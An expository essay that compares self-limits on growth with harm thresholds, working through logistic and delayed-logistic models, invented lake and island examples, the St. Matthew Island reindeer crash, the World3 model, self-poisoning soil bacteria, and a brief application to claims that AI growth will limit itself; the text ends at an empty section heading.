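# When the limits on runaway growth are themselves the catastrophe

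## What a limit on growth is, and whom it protects

Growth can reach a limit with or without a disaster. Predators released on an island may multiply until they have eaten nearly all their prey, and then all but a few starve. Human population growth has also slowed, from about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s to roughly half that, but this happened mainly because couples had fewer children, at a time when most people were living longer than their parents.

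We can call anything whose growth causes further growth a *spreading process*. Populations, epidemics, credit booms and automated industries are all examples. More rabbits have more young, infected people infect others, and in a credit boom banks lend more as house prices rise, which pushes prices up again. No spreading process can grow forever, because each depends on something finite. People sometimes offer this as reassurance about invasive species, credit and, lately, artificial intelligence. How reassuring it is depends on whether the limit arrives before or after the harm.

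*Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (2017), a review by Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, eighteen ecologists in all, reports that people have used the boom-bust pattern, in which an invader's numbers shoot up and then collapse, as a reason to leave troublesome invaders alone. That would make sense if harmful invasions usually became harmless by themselves, because waiting costs less than control. The review also cites a Dutch survey in which an overwhelming majority of respondents thought that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion.

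### Exponential and logistic growth

The simplest model of a spreading process is exponential growth, in which every member of a population adds to it at a constant rate:

dN/dt = rN

N is the size of the population, dN/dt is the rate at which it changes, and r is the growth rate per head, which for animals means births minus deaths. A population that starts at N₀ reaches N₀e^(rt) after time t. Its doubling time is constant at ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r, which is roughly ten years at 7 percent growth a year. Each doubling adds an amount equal to the entire previous size, so a process at one eighth of a dangerous size may look small and yet be only three doublings away from it.

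In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published a correction for crowding. As a population fills its surroundings, food and space run short, births fall and deaths rise. If each additional member lowers the per-head growth rate by the same small amount a, that rate becomes r − aN, and it reaches zero when N equals r/a. Writing K for that size gives the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

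K is the *carrying capacity*, the population that an environment can support indefinitely. The bracket lowers the growth rate per head as N rises. When N is 1 percent of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exponential. At half of K, the rate per head has fallen by half, and at K growth stops. The graph of population against time is S-shaped.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a floating weed covers 10 hectares of a lake. It doubles every year while nutrients are plentiful, and the lake has enough nutrients for 1,000 hectares of weed. The weed covers about 20 hectares after one year, 139 after four, 564 after seven and 912 after ten. Without the nutrient limit, it would cover 10,240 hectares after ten years.

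Real populations fit the curve to varying degrees. The University of Minnesota textbook chapter *Population Growth and Regulation* gives yeast in a test tube as the classic case, because its growth levels off as it uses up its nutrients, while wild sheep and harbour seals depart from the ideal shape. K is also less definite than the equation suggests. Sayre's *The Genesis, History, and Limits of Carrying Capacity* traces the term to international shipping around 1840, where it described a property of manufactured things. Writers began to apply it to living organisms and natural systems only in the 1870s, and scholars in numerous fields have criticised it since. Unlike a ship's capacity, which is set by design, a northern forest's capacity for deer depends on the winter, when food is scarcest, and changes as the habitat does.

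### The self-limit and the harm threshold

Carrying capacity is one example of a *self-limit*, which is the size at which a spreading process stops growing because of its own effects or needs, without anyone intervening. A *bystander* is a person, species or institution that is affected by a spreading process but does not direct it. The *harm threshold*, H, is the size at which bystanders suffer serious or irreversible damage. The self-limit depends on what the process needs or tolerates, while H depends on what the bystanders tolerate. Pairing K with H is an original framing, not standard terminology, although several fields have come close to it.

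Nothing in the logistic equation makes K smaller than H. H does not appear in the equation at all.

Suppose the fish in the lake begin to suffocate once the weed covers 300 hectares. If the lake is poor in nutrients, so that K is only 250, the weed levels off at 250 hectares and the fish survive, though nobody did anything to protect them. If the lake is rich and K is 1,000, the weed passes 300 hectares after about 5.4 years, compared with 4.9 years if there were no limit. The limit in the rich lake will eventually stop the weed, but it delays the harm to the fish by only about six months.

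Early measurements would do little to distinguish the two lakes. After the first year, the weed covers 19.2 hectares in the poor lake and 19.8 in the rich one, a difference most surveys would miss. The limit on growth is still too weak at that stage to show how strong it will become.

White-tailed deer are a real case of K above H. According to the forestry page *Carrying Capacity*, a herd at carrying capacity can damage the regrowth of timber trees and the understory plants on which many other wild species depend. The land can feed that many deer, but other species suffer. Wildlife managers have a term that partly addresses this problem. Wildlife Illinois' *Managing Wildlife Habitat and People* pairs biological carrying capacity, the number of animals that an environment can support indefinitely, with a "social carrying-capacity" for managing relations between wildlife and people. Social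 carrying capacity works somewhat like H with humans as the only bystanders.

Entomologists who protect crops compare a pest's long-run average density with the lowest density that does economic damage. Some aphids on Californian alfalfa never reach the damaging level, even in the years when they are most numerous, so farmers can ignore them. Houseflies in milking sheds are usually above that level, so the natural controls that keep their numbers fairly steady are of little use to the dairy.

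The two thresholds can differ because a limit responds only to things that affect the growth. Dying fish slow the weed only if the weed needs live fish. Economists call the human version an *externality*, a cost of an activity that falls on people who did not choose it. Such a cost can rise very high without slowing the activity. In some processes the bystanders do affect the growth, but often because they are its food or its hosts. Their loss is then what slows the growth, so the limit can hardly come in time to protect them. Bystanders fare better when the process is more fragile than they are, because it stops before they are badly affected.

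Outside ecology there is rarely a carrying capacity in the strict sense, but growth can still limit itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a more general form in which the rate of growth equals f(A) − g(A), where A is the size of whatever is growing, f is the drive and g is a drag that begins near zero. Growth levels off when the drag catches up with the drive. The logistic equation is the special case in which f is rA and g is rA²/K. The drag might come from exhausted resources or from the strain of managing something very large and complicated, but in both cases the formula has no term for anyone else's welfare.

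H is also a simplification. Trout may die at a level that carp survive, so each kind of bystander in a lake has its own harm threshold, and damage often builds up gradually rather than starting at a threshold. Strayer and colleagues point out that the relation between an invader's numbers and its impact can be nonlinear or lag by years. For most purposes, the threshold that matters is the one for irreversible damage.

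### Overshoot

Even a self-limit below the harm threshold does not guarantee safety, because growth can pass K before settling there. This *overshoot*, growth past the level that can last followed by decline, happens when the limit takes effect late.

In the poor lake, K is 250 hectares and H is 300. The weed's growth each year may depend on how much of it the lake held a year earlier, because the mud keeps releasing old nutrients after the water has begun to run short. In that case, the weed exceeds K, peaks at about 329 hectares in the seventh year, falls to 208 by the tenth and settles towards 250 after a few smaller swings. The long-run level is harmless, but the seventh-year peak is above H and could harm the fish.

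| Year | No limit | Rich lake, K = 1,000 | Poor lake, K = 250 | Poor lake, brake one year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 39 | 36 | 38 |
| 4 | 160 | 139 | 100 | 131 |
| 6 | 640 | 393 | 182 | 297 |
| 7 | 1,280 | 564 | 211 | 329 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 721 | 229 | 288 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 912 | 244 | 208 |

*Hectares of weed in the invented lake; H is 300 throughout. The last column moves forward in yearly steps, the others continuously.*

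For the first four years, the late-braking weed in the poor lake looks much like the weed in the rich lake. Someone who knew that K was 250 but didn't know about the delay would have expected the fish to be fine.

The mud in this example is a *buffer*, a store or sink that absorbs the effects of growth for a while and so hides them. Leaf litter on a forest floor can be one too. Strayer and colleagues mention a suggestion that some invading earthworms in northeastern North America boom while they eat through the accumulated litter and bust as it runs down. The *feedback delay* is the time between growth and the moment its consequences slow it. This delay causes overshoot, whereas a lag in the process driving growth gives everyone more time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* discusses lags of the second kind, in the loops through which AI would improve AI, as a reason to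 expect a less sudden takeoff.

What happens after the peak depends partly on *hysteresis*, in which a system doesn't return to its old state when the cause of the change goes away. Some lakes have two stable conditions, one clear and full of plants, the other turbid and full of algae, and reversing a shift between them takes a different amount of change than causing it did. So the weed can collapse without the fish recovering, and the boom-bust argument for leaving invaders alone tends to conflate the two.

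An *imposed limit* is one that people set deliberately, such as a law, a quarantine or a cull. Unlike a self-limit, it can take H into account, but it must also allow for delay. Crop entomologists, for example, advise farmers to act when pest density is still somewhat below the level that does economic damage, so that the treatment has time to work. Strayer and colleagues warn that when people have deliberately suppressed an outbreak, its decline is no evidence that the invader would have faded on its own.

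### What people mean when they say AI will limit itself

Worries about AI are usually about an *intelligence explosion*, a proposed feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research and so speed up their own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. People who expect AI growth to limit itself think that the loop will run short of resources, perhaps training data or *compute* (the computing power used to train and run AI systems), or that each improvement will take more effort than the last. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* adds a historical argument that every earlier runaway process must have met a limit, because the Earth still exists in its current form. One reader replied that "feedback loops have a cap" is much easier to defend than the claim that AI will reach its cap before it can hurt humanity on a catastrophic scale. If K is the cap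 and H is the level at which AI could do that much harm, the harder claim to defend is that K is below H.

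## Limits that act too late: delay and depletion

In the poor lake, a delay of one year was enough to carry the weed past the level that harms the fish. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put this kind of delay into the logistic equation in 1948:

dN/dt = rN(t)[1 − N(t − T)/K]

T is the feedback delay, so the strength of the brake on growth today depends on how large the population was a time T earlier. Hutchinson was thinking of water fleas. Ruan (2006) explains in *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* that the size of a water flea's clutch depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed, not when they hatch. Before they hatch, other mothers release their young, and the culture may fill up well before births stop.

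### The delayed logistic

A population that follows this equation keeps growing for exactly T after it passes K, because until then the bracket still contains a size below K. With no brake, it would multiply by e^(rT) in that time, so the outcome depends on the product rT, and a short delay with fast growth is as bad as a long delay with slow growth if rT is the same. Since 1/r is roughly the time a population needs to change much in size, rT compares the delay with that time. A year's delay matters little for elephants but a lot for mice, which can multiply many times over in a year.

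If rT is below 1/e, or about 0.37, the population rises smoothly to K. Between 1/e and π/2, about 1.57, it overshoots K and swings around it, but the swings shrink until the population settles. Above π/2, the population cycles between boom and bust indefinitely, with each cycle lasting about 4T when rT is just above π/2.

Both thresholds come from analysing small departures from K. When the gap X between N and K is small, the equation reduces to dX/dt = −rX(t − T). In a smooth approach, X shrinks like e^(−st) for some positive s. Substituting this gives rT = sT·e^(−sT). The right-hand side is at most 1/e, so a smooth approach is impossible when rT is larger than that. At rT = π/2, the reduced equation has the solution X = cos(rt), a swing that neither grows nor dies away. With a longer delay, the swings grow. Large departures are harder to analyse. In 1955 the mathematician E. M. Wright showed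 that the population settles from any positive starting size if rT is below 3/2, and conjectured that this holds up to π/2. Jan Bouwe van den Berg and Jonathan Jaquette completed the proof in 2018 with the help of a computer.

Once rT passes π/2, the swings grow very quickly. The ecologist Robert May calculated that the ratio of peak to trough is about 2.6 when rT is 1.6 and about 42 when rT is 2. Turchin (2003), in *Complex Population Dynamics*, points out how sensitive the ratio then becomes, rising from roughly 1,000 to 3,000 as rT goes from 2.4 to 2.5. A real population that falls to a thousandth of its peak may well die out, and Strayer and colleagues list long lags among the possible reasons an invader booms and then vanishes.

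Suppose a faster weed gets into the poor lake, one that quadruples each year, rather than doubling, while nutrients are plentiful. K is still 250 hectares, the fish still begin to suffocate at 300, and the mud still hides the shortage for a year. Each year the weed multiplies by 4^(1 − P/250), where P is the area it covered a year before the step begins. Between the second and third years P is only 39, so the weed more than triples, from 149 hectares to 480. That is already almost twice what the lake can support, but P is only 149 over the following year, so the weed grows again, to 839. The shortage then takes effect, and the weed shrinks to 235 hectares and, a year later, to 9.

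| Year | Weed that doubles | Weed that quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 38 | 149 |
| 3 | 73 | 480 |
| 4 | 131 | 839 |
| 5 | 214 | 235 |
| 6 | 297 | 9 |
| 7 | 329 | 10 |
| 9 | 232 | 141 |
| 11 | 219 | 840 |

*Hectares of weed in the invented poor lake, where K is 250 and the brake acts a year late.*

Where the slower weed passes 300 hectares once and narrowly, the faster one reaches almost three times that level and does so again seven years later. Neither the lake nor the delay has changed. (Moving in yearly steps adds about six months to the average delay, which makes rT roughly 1 for the slower weed and 2 for the faster.)

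Hutchinson's equation is good evidence that delay can turn a smooth limit into a crash, but it is poor evidence about why a given population crashed. In the 1950s the Australian entomologist A. J. Nicholson kept sheep blowflies in cages on a fixed food supply, and their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days for nearly two years. The equation reproduces this cycle only with a delay of about nine days, whereas Ruan gives the real delay as about fifteen. A later model, which treats births and deaths separately and applies the delay only to births, matches both the cycle and the real delay. Turchin thinks the delayed logistic is too simple to explain any particular cycle. He also thinks ecologists were misguided to search their rodent data for the nine-month delay it suggested, since predators and prey can produce such cycles with no explicit delay.

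### Living on a stock

A population can crash even in a model without a delay term if it lives on a resource that took a long time to build up.

A hypothetical island has 10,000 loads of lichen. Each animal eats one load a winter and 200 loads grow back each year, up to the original 10,000, so the island can feed 200 animals indefinitely. A herd of 100 arrives and grows by 30 percent a year as long as every animal gets enough to eat.

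| Winter | Animals | Loads left, fixed regrowth | Loads left, regrowth of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 220 | 9,980 | 9,980 |
| 8 | 627 | 9,010 | 8,950 |
| 11 | 1,379 | 6,360 | 6,130 |
| 12 | 1,792 | 4,770 | 4,420 |
| 13 | 2,330 | 2,640 | 2,130 |
| 14 | 3,029 | 200 | 510 |

*An invented island. The lichen columns give what is left after the winter's grazing and the year's regrowth.*

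The herd passes 200 in the fourth winter, and every animal still eats its fill for nine more winters. After the eleventh winter, nearly two thirds of the lichen remains, and someone who looked only at the animals would find them healthy and multiplying. In the fourteenth winter, the 3,029 animals need more than the 2,640 loads left, and several hundred starve. The survivors eat everything, and the next winter there is food for 200. The animals respond to hunger at once, but the stock of lichen keeps them from going hungry until it is nearly gone.

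In that version the island's carrying capacity is 200 both before the herd arrives and after the crash. The last column of the table instead assumes that the lichen grows back each year by 2 percent of whatever is left, and that 500 loads grow in crevices the animals can't reach. At first this makes almost no difference, because 2 percent of a full island is also about 200 loads. But after the fourteenth winter only the 500 loads in the crevices remain, and 2 percent of that is 10, so the island can feed only 10 animals instead of about 200. If nothing grazed it, the lichen would need about 150 years to grow back.

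In the ordinary logistic equation, the carrying capacity K is fixed. If overuse lowers K, the population falls towards a level that is also falling, and returning to the old K may take far longer than the boom did.

### The reindeer of St. Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St. Matthew Island in the Bering Sea as an emergency food supply for the men at a radio navigation station. The men soon left, and the reindeer had the 128-square-mile island to themselves, with no wolves and thick mats of lichen to eat in winter. The biologist David Klein counted about 1,350 of them in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963. When he came back in 1966, he found 42 alive and many skeletons. Only one of the 42 was known to be male, and he was probably infertile. There were no calves, and the last reindeer seems to have died in 1982.

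Klein's 1968 paper, which Lee (2023) reproduces in *Note to File*, gives evidence of what happened in between. In 1957 the females weighed 24 to 53 percent more than those in domestic herds, and the males 46 to 61 percent more. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) describes the animals' condition that summer as excellent. But grazing and trampling had already badly worn the lichen on the main wintering grounds, and the wind had carried off the broken pieces. By 1963 adult females had lost 38 percent of their 1957 weight and adult males 43 percent, which brought them down to about the weight of domestic reindeer. The lichen mat on St. Matthew's old wintering grounds was seldom more than one centimetre deep, compared with 8 to 12 centimetres on neighbouring Hall Island, which the reindeer never reached.

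Reindeer specialists of the time put the safe density on such ranges at 13 to 18 animals per square mile. St. Matthew had 10.5 in 1957 and 46.9 in 1963. At the growth rate between those counts, the herd would have passed the top of the safe range by about 1959, four or five years before the crash, and given the state of the lichen in 1957, even 13 may have been too many. Klein, in *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island*, describes the lichen as a finite resource that had accumulated over many years. Annual growth could replace only a fraction of it, as in the example of the invented island.

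The marrow cavities of the reindeer's bones held no fat, which shows that they starved. The size of the fetuses among the skeletons shows that their mothers died in late February and March 1964. That winter was one of the worst on record in the Bering Sea. On Nunivak Island, about 250 miles to the east, snow lay 48 inches deep in April, the most for that month in 20 years of measurements. Klein blamed the deaths on a combination of too many animals, too little lichen, and deep snow over the lichen that remained.

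In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, the biologists Miller, Barry and Calvert argue that the winter caused the crash more or less alone. Klein had reported that calves fell from 75 per 100 cows in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which suggests a food shortage. They traced the 75 to a small sample that Klein himself had earlier rejected as biased, and the better figure for 1957 is also about 60. The herd was still growing by 28 percent a year between 1957 and 1963. They say a herd running out of food declines over several years, as the one on St. Paul Island did after 1938, and doesn't lose 99 percent of its animals in one winter. They also point to wild caribou in the Canadian Arctic that died in similar proportions when they were extremely sparse. On Bathurst Island, 83 percent died in a single year from a starting density of 0.03 per square kilometre, compared with 18 on St. Matthew before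 its crash.

The correction to the calf figures looks right to me in substance, and it removes one of Klein's better signs of slow decline.

 

The argument from fast growth is weaker, because a herd living on a stock also grows at full speed until the stock runs out, as the invented herd did. Miller and colleagues answer that sedges and grasses had spread as the lichen went and the willows had hardly declined, so the reindeer were not down to their last food. Against that, Klein noted that the reindeer on St. Paul came through the same winter well, and that Nunivak lost many animals without a general collapse. Nobody recorded the weather on St. Matthew, though, so the winter may have been worse there. Klein later reconstructed it with two climatologists, and the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports their conclusion that deep, crusted snow kept the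 animals from food that was already depleted. The storms probably determined the date of the crash and much of its size. Even Miller and colleagues expected the loss of the lichen to bring the herd down eventually, though more slowly and perhaps less completely.

Whatever killed the reindeer came too late to save the lichen, which was mostly gone by the summer of 1963, before the first snow of that winter. In Klein's marked plots, lichen covered 74 percent of the ground in 1957, 13 percent in 1963 and 31 percent in 1985. Those cover figures overstate the recovery because the new growth was thin. By weight, the living lichen in 1985 came to 8 percent of that on Hall Island, and most of it belonged to species that reindeer don't much like. Moss had taken over a third of the ground. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*,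 found that total lichen had risen only from 6 percent of the Hall Island level in 1985 to 12 percent in 2005, 41 years after the crash. They attributed the slow recovery partly to a warmer and drier climate.

People can intervene sooner. The reindeer on Hagemeister Island, also in Alaska, overgrazed the lichen but were gone by 1993, while some of it remained. *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska* estimates that the lichen needs 34 to 41 years to recover enough for grazing.

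### Catton and *The Limits to Growth*

The American sociologist William Catton applied this kind of reasoning to people in *Overshoot* (1980). He used "phantom carrying capacity" to mean extra capacity that depends on supplies that will run out. His main example was fossil fuels, which are stores of ancient plant growth. A society that burns them to make fertiliser and run tractors can feed many more people than one year's sunlight would allow. Catton called this drawdown, and thought industrial societies had mistaken it for a lasting increase in what the Earth could support.

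His accounting is convincing, but his prediction of how things end is less so. A reindeer can't replace lichen with something else or decide to have fewer calves, whereas people do both. Eight years earlier, *The Limits to Growth* had used a computer model to try to determine whether people would do so in time.

Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of businesspeople, scientists and officials. Their model, World3, simulates how world population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another. More capital produces more goods, but it also uses up resources and pollutes. As the best ores run out, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting what remains. In the "standard run", which assumes that the habits of the time continue, this demand for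 capital eventually exceeds what industry can invest. Industrial output collapses in the first half of the twenty-first century, and population falls later. If the initial resources are doubled, industry grows further before pollution causes it to collapse.

The book and its 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, describe when to expect each ending. Growth levels off smoothly if people get accurate news of the limits and respond at once, or if they stop before the limits force them to. If the news or the response comes late, growth overshoots. The result is oscillation, as with the weed in the lake, if the limit withstands overuse or recovers from it quickly, and collapse, as with the lichen, if overuse wears the limit away. According to the books, the real world has both the delays and the fragile limits. One of their examples is the pesticide DDT, whose level in fish, by their calculation, would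 keep rising for more than ten years after farmers began to use less of it.

Growth in World3 can also level off. In the "stabilized world" run, people limit family size and the growth of industrial capital, and adopt cleaner and more economical technology, early enough for both population and output to hold steady. The same policies no longer work when they are introduced in 2000 instead of 1975.

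Several researchers have since compared these runs with what happened. The physicist Graham Turner found in 2008 that the data since 1970 were closest to the standard run. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios. The closest matches were instead the run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with very rapid technical progress, in which output declines without a collapse. The stabilized world fitted worst. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match the historical data as closely as possible. Their version still overshoots and collapses, with somewhat higher and later peaks than in the 1972 version.

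None of this is strong evidence that a collapse is coming. Herrington noted that the differences in fit between the scenarios were often small. This is unavoidable, because the scenarios share most of their history and diverge only near the peak. Early surveys of the two invented lakes had the same weakness. Nebel and colleagues warn that their calibration holds only for the rising part of the curves, because a society in decline would probably change the relationships that the model takes as given. The comparisons show that the world has not yet left the paths on which World3 overshoots, but they can't show what happens after the peak.

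### Prices and substitution

Economists disliked the model from the start. World3 contains no prices, whereas in a market a metal becomes more expensive as it grows scarce, which gives its users a reason to use less, recycle more, look for new deposits or switch to something else. Robert Solow argued in the 1970s that if other things can replace natural resources easily enough, running out of one would not be a catastrophe. William Nordhaus criticised World3's predecessor for leaving out technical progress and substitution, and for relying on very little data. A group at the University of Sussex found that steady yearly improvements in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control could put off the collapse in World3 indefinitely if they continued for long enough.

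A price can shorten the feedback delay. A copper mine owner who expects a shortage in ten years can earn more by holding some copper back, which raises the price today, long before the ore is gone. This could not happen with the lichen on St. Matthew, because nobody owned it and no reindeer could benefit from saving it.

The history of metals mostly supports the economists. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would be cheaper in 1990, after inflation, and all five were. Simon had some luck with the dates, because Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods, but the world has not run short of any of the five. The shift in Herrington's results is also consistent with this, because the standard run, in which scarce resources cause industry to collapse, is no longer among the best matches.

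The defenders of *The Limits to Growth* reply that substitution takes time and capital, so it is also delayed, and that prices signal scarcity only for things that somebody owns and sells. When anyone can fish a stock, a higher price for the remaining fish pays for more boats to catch them. Most pollution is an externality and has no price unless a government sets one.

After that reply, the economists' case still holds for copper but is much weaker for the atmosphere. Markets deal best with limits on a growing industry's inputs, because shortages raise the industry's own costs. They give much less warning about limits on its waste.

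## Bacteria that poison their own surroundings

Waste that harms only bystanders does nothing to slow the process that makes it. Even when the waste also harms its producer, growth may not slow in time to save the producer. *Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) describes a soil bacterium that grew at full speed and within a day made its surroundings so acidic that every cell died.

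### The experiment

The bacterium, a species of *Paenibacillus*, secretes organic acids as it feeds on sugar but can't survive in acid. The researchers grew it at 30°C in shaken tubes of neutral liquid containing 1 percent glucose and small amounts of other nutrients. Every hour they counted the living cells and measured the pH, a scale on which 7 is neutral and each step down means a tenfold increase in acidity. The population grew until the pH had fallen to about 4, a thousand times more acidic than at the start, and then suddenly began to die. After 24 hours the researchers found no viable cells. (Their test gave cells 48 hours to form colonies on rich food, so it could have missed very slow ones.)

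To check that the acid was responsible, they varied the amount of phosphate in the liquid. Phosphate is a chemical buffer, which means it takes up acid and limits the fall in pH.

| Phosphate (millimoles per litre, mM) | After one day | With daily transfer to fresh liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Extinct, whatever the starting density | Extinct on the first day |
| 26 | Dense cultures die, sparse ones grow | Numbers swing up and down |
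| 100 | Grows, whatever the starting density | Returns to the same density every day |

The extinction at 10 mM phosphate makes chemical sense, because the glucose in a litre of this liquid could yield up to about 110 millimoles of acid, but the phosphate in it can take up only about 4 millimoles at neutral pH.

At 26 mM, a dense culture acidified the liquid and died within the day, while a sparse one survived the day. The researchers then moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid every 24 hours. A large population tended to leave few survivors for the next day, which then had room to grow into a large population again. The populations in the four parallel cultures rose and fell in quite different patterns, so the swings probably don't form a regular cycle. The swings also depended on the daily transfer, which took the bacteria out of the acid they had produced.

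Harsher conditions could save the bacteria. With little glucose, they reached lower densities, hardly changed the pH and survived, but about 0.2 percent was enough for them to kill themselves. At 1 percent glucose, a moderate dose of alcohol, salt or the antibiotic kanamycin, which people use to kill bacteria or preserve food, also kept the population alive by slowing its growth. Without the added substance, the bacteria died from the acid they produced, while too high a dose killed them directly.

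All these counts were taken at 24 hours, and the timing matters more for some results than for others. A small amount of sugar can yield only a small amount of acid, however long the bacteria stay in the tube, but an antibiotic counts as a rescue even if it only delays the acid past the first day. A companion study, *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, found a similar effect when phosphate was added to another bacterium, *Pseudomonas veronii*, which kills itself by making its surroundings too alkaline. The extra phosphate often hardly changed the final pH, but saved the population by delaying the change.

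To find out how common self-destruction is, Ratzke and colleagues started with 119 strains of bacteria from a single grain of soil weighing about a milligram. They chose the strains that changed the pH most and grew them with glucose, which bacteria can turn into acid, and urea, which many turn into alkaline ammonia. Five strains died at 10 mM of phosphate but grew at 100 mM. Four grew more slowly at the lower concentration, eleven grew about equally well at both, and one did better with less phosphate. These counts add up to 21 strains, but the total in the paper's text is 22, with no explanation for the difference.

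Either way, a little under a quarter of the tested strains destroyed themselves. *Consumed to death*, the researchers' popular account in TheScienceBreaker, gives the figure as about a quarter of "a variety of soil microbes". This makes the effect sound more common than the survey shows, because the tested strains were the most likely to poison themselves. Five out of all 119 strains would be about 4 percent.

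### A carrying capacity of zero

In the logistic equation, crowding eases as soon as numbers fall, so a population above its carrying capacity shrinks back to that level and stays there. But acid remains after the cells that made it have died, so the *Paenibacillus* population goes straight from growth to death without leveling off. Ratzke and colleagues describe this as the carrying capacity falling to zero. They regard it as an extreme form of overshoot, because a population that overshoots usually recovers at a lower density.

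A small change to the logistic equation has the same effect:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − cNA, where dA/dt = N

A is the total waste produced so far, in units chosen so that each cell adds one unit per unit of time, and c measures how poisonous the waste is. This is Volterra's population model. No population can last in it, however small c is, because A rises as long as any cells are alive, and eventually the deaths it causes outnumber births.

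If food is plentiful enough to ignore K, dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dA = r − cA. A population that starts at N₀ is therefore N₀ + rA − cA²/2 when the waste reaches A. It peaks when A equals r/c and vanishes when A is about twice that, so the population produces about half the waste while growing and the rest while shrinking.

There is little warning either. While growth is nearly exponential, the waste doubles about as often as the population does, so there is still little of it a few doublings before it becomes deadly. Phosphate makes even that small amount harder to detect by keeping the pH fairly steady until most of its buffering capacity is gone. Real *Paenibacillus* dies more abruptly than the equation suggests. According to the researchers' popular account, a thriving population can be dying a few minutes later.

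### Why restraint may not evolve

Natural selection mostly favours whatever helps an individual leave more descendants than its neighbours, which may explain why *Paenibacillus* has not evolved to make less acid. Among a billion cells, one that made half as much acid would lower the total by one part in two billion. It alone would feed more slowly, and the descendants of its faster neighbours would soon outnumber its own. Ratzke and colleagues suggest this explanation but call it speculation. Each of their tubes held a single strain, so any such competition must have happened earlier, outside the laboratory.

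Biologists often compare such cases with the "tragedy of the commons", the ecologist Garrett Hardin's story of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the loss of grass, so each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, note that most of these conflicts do not end in ruin. Trees waste energy on tall trunks because their neighbours do, and a forest of short trees would be more productive, but the tall forest survives. Cape honey bee colonies, however, can collapse when workers lay their own eggs instead of helping the colony.

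When selection destroys the population it acts on, biologists call the process evolutionary suicide. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, define it as a viable population adapting in such a way that it can no longer persist. Daniel Rankin and Andrés López-Sepulcre reviewed the idea in 2005. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a simple model of it, which looks like this with some of the letters changed:

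dN/dt = N[aN/(1 + N) − d − bN] − sNC

dC/dt = esNC − mC − qC²

N is the density of a living food supply and C is the density of its consumers. The food organisms need one another to breed, so their birth rate per head, aN/(1 + N), falls towards zero when they are scarce. Their death rate is set by d and b. Each consumer harvests with intensity s and turns food into offspring with efficiency e. Consumers die at a basic rate m, plus qC from competition among them.

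Once the two populations have settled, the consumers' growth rate per head, esN − m − qC, is zero. A rare mutant that harvests with intensity s′ experiences the same N and C, so its growth rate is es′N − m − qC, which equals e(s′ − s)N. This is positive whenever s′ is larger than s and any food remains. Mutants that harvest more intensely therefore always spread, and s keeps rising.

| Harvesting intensity, s | Food left, as % of the unharvested level | Consumers |
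|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 89 | 92 |
| 0.6 | 74 | 122 |
| 0.8 | 56 | 123 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 81 |
| 1.03 | 0 | 0 |

*Long-run levels for invented values: a = 1.8, b = 0.8, d = 0.1, e = 1, m = 0.08 and q = 3. The last column gives C in thousandths.*

Up to an intensity of about 0.7, harder harvesting supports more consumers. Beyond that it supports fewer, but each mutant that harvests harder still does better than its neighbours. Just above 1.02, the food can no longer replace what the consumers take, and both populations die out, although the consumers are still at nearly half their peak immediately before.

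Evolutionary suicide has to be sudden. Gyllenberg explains that it starts from a fairly high density and can't happen to a population that gradually becomes rarer. A population close to zero barely changes its surroundings. A mutant that can't survive in those surroundings has no advantage there, so selection won't drive the population to extinction.

This model is about using up food, whereas *Paenibacillus* dies of its own waste. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Cancer Metabolism* models a more similar case, a population of cells in which some burn sugar fast and release lactic acid. The population grows at first, but with the paper's parameter values, the acid kills cells faster than they can multiply once the fast burners make up about 10 percent of the total.

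There is much less evidence from living populations. Rankin and colleagues cite an experiment with *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium whose cells cooperate to build structures that release spores. Cheats that did not help build them made more spores, took over and drove the population to extinction. But *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models and has received little attention from empirical researchers. It is also hard to study in the wild because a population that has destroyed itself can no longer be examined.

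Selection can also favour restraint. If an organism's neighbours are mostly relatives, it damages copies of its own genes when it ruins their surroundings. In many insect colonies, workers eat the eggs that other workers lay, which removes most of the benefit of laying them. An animal may also gain nothing by taking more, for example when it already holds more territory than it can use. Some bacteria sense crowding and change their metabolism before they poison their surroundings. Restraint may therefore evolve when a process harms itself, but the harm alone doesn't ensure that it will.

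### Medea and Gaia

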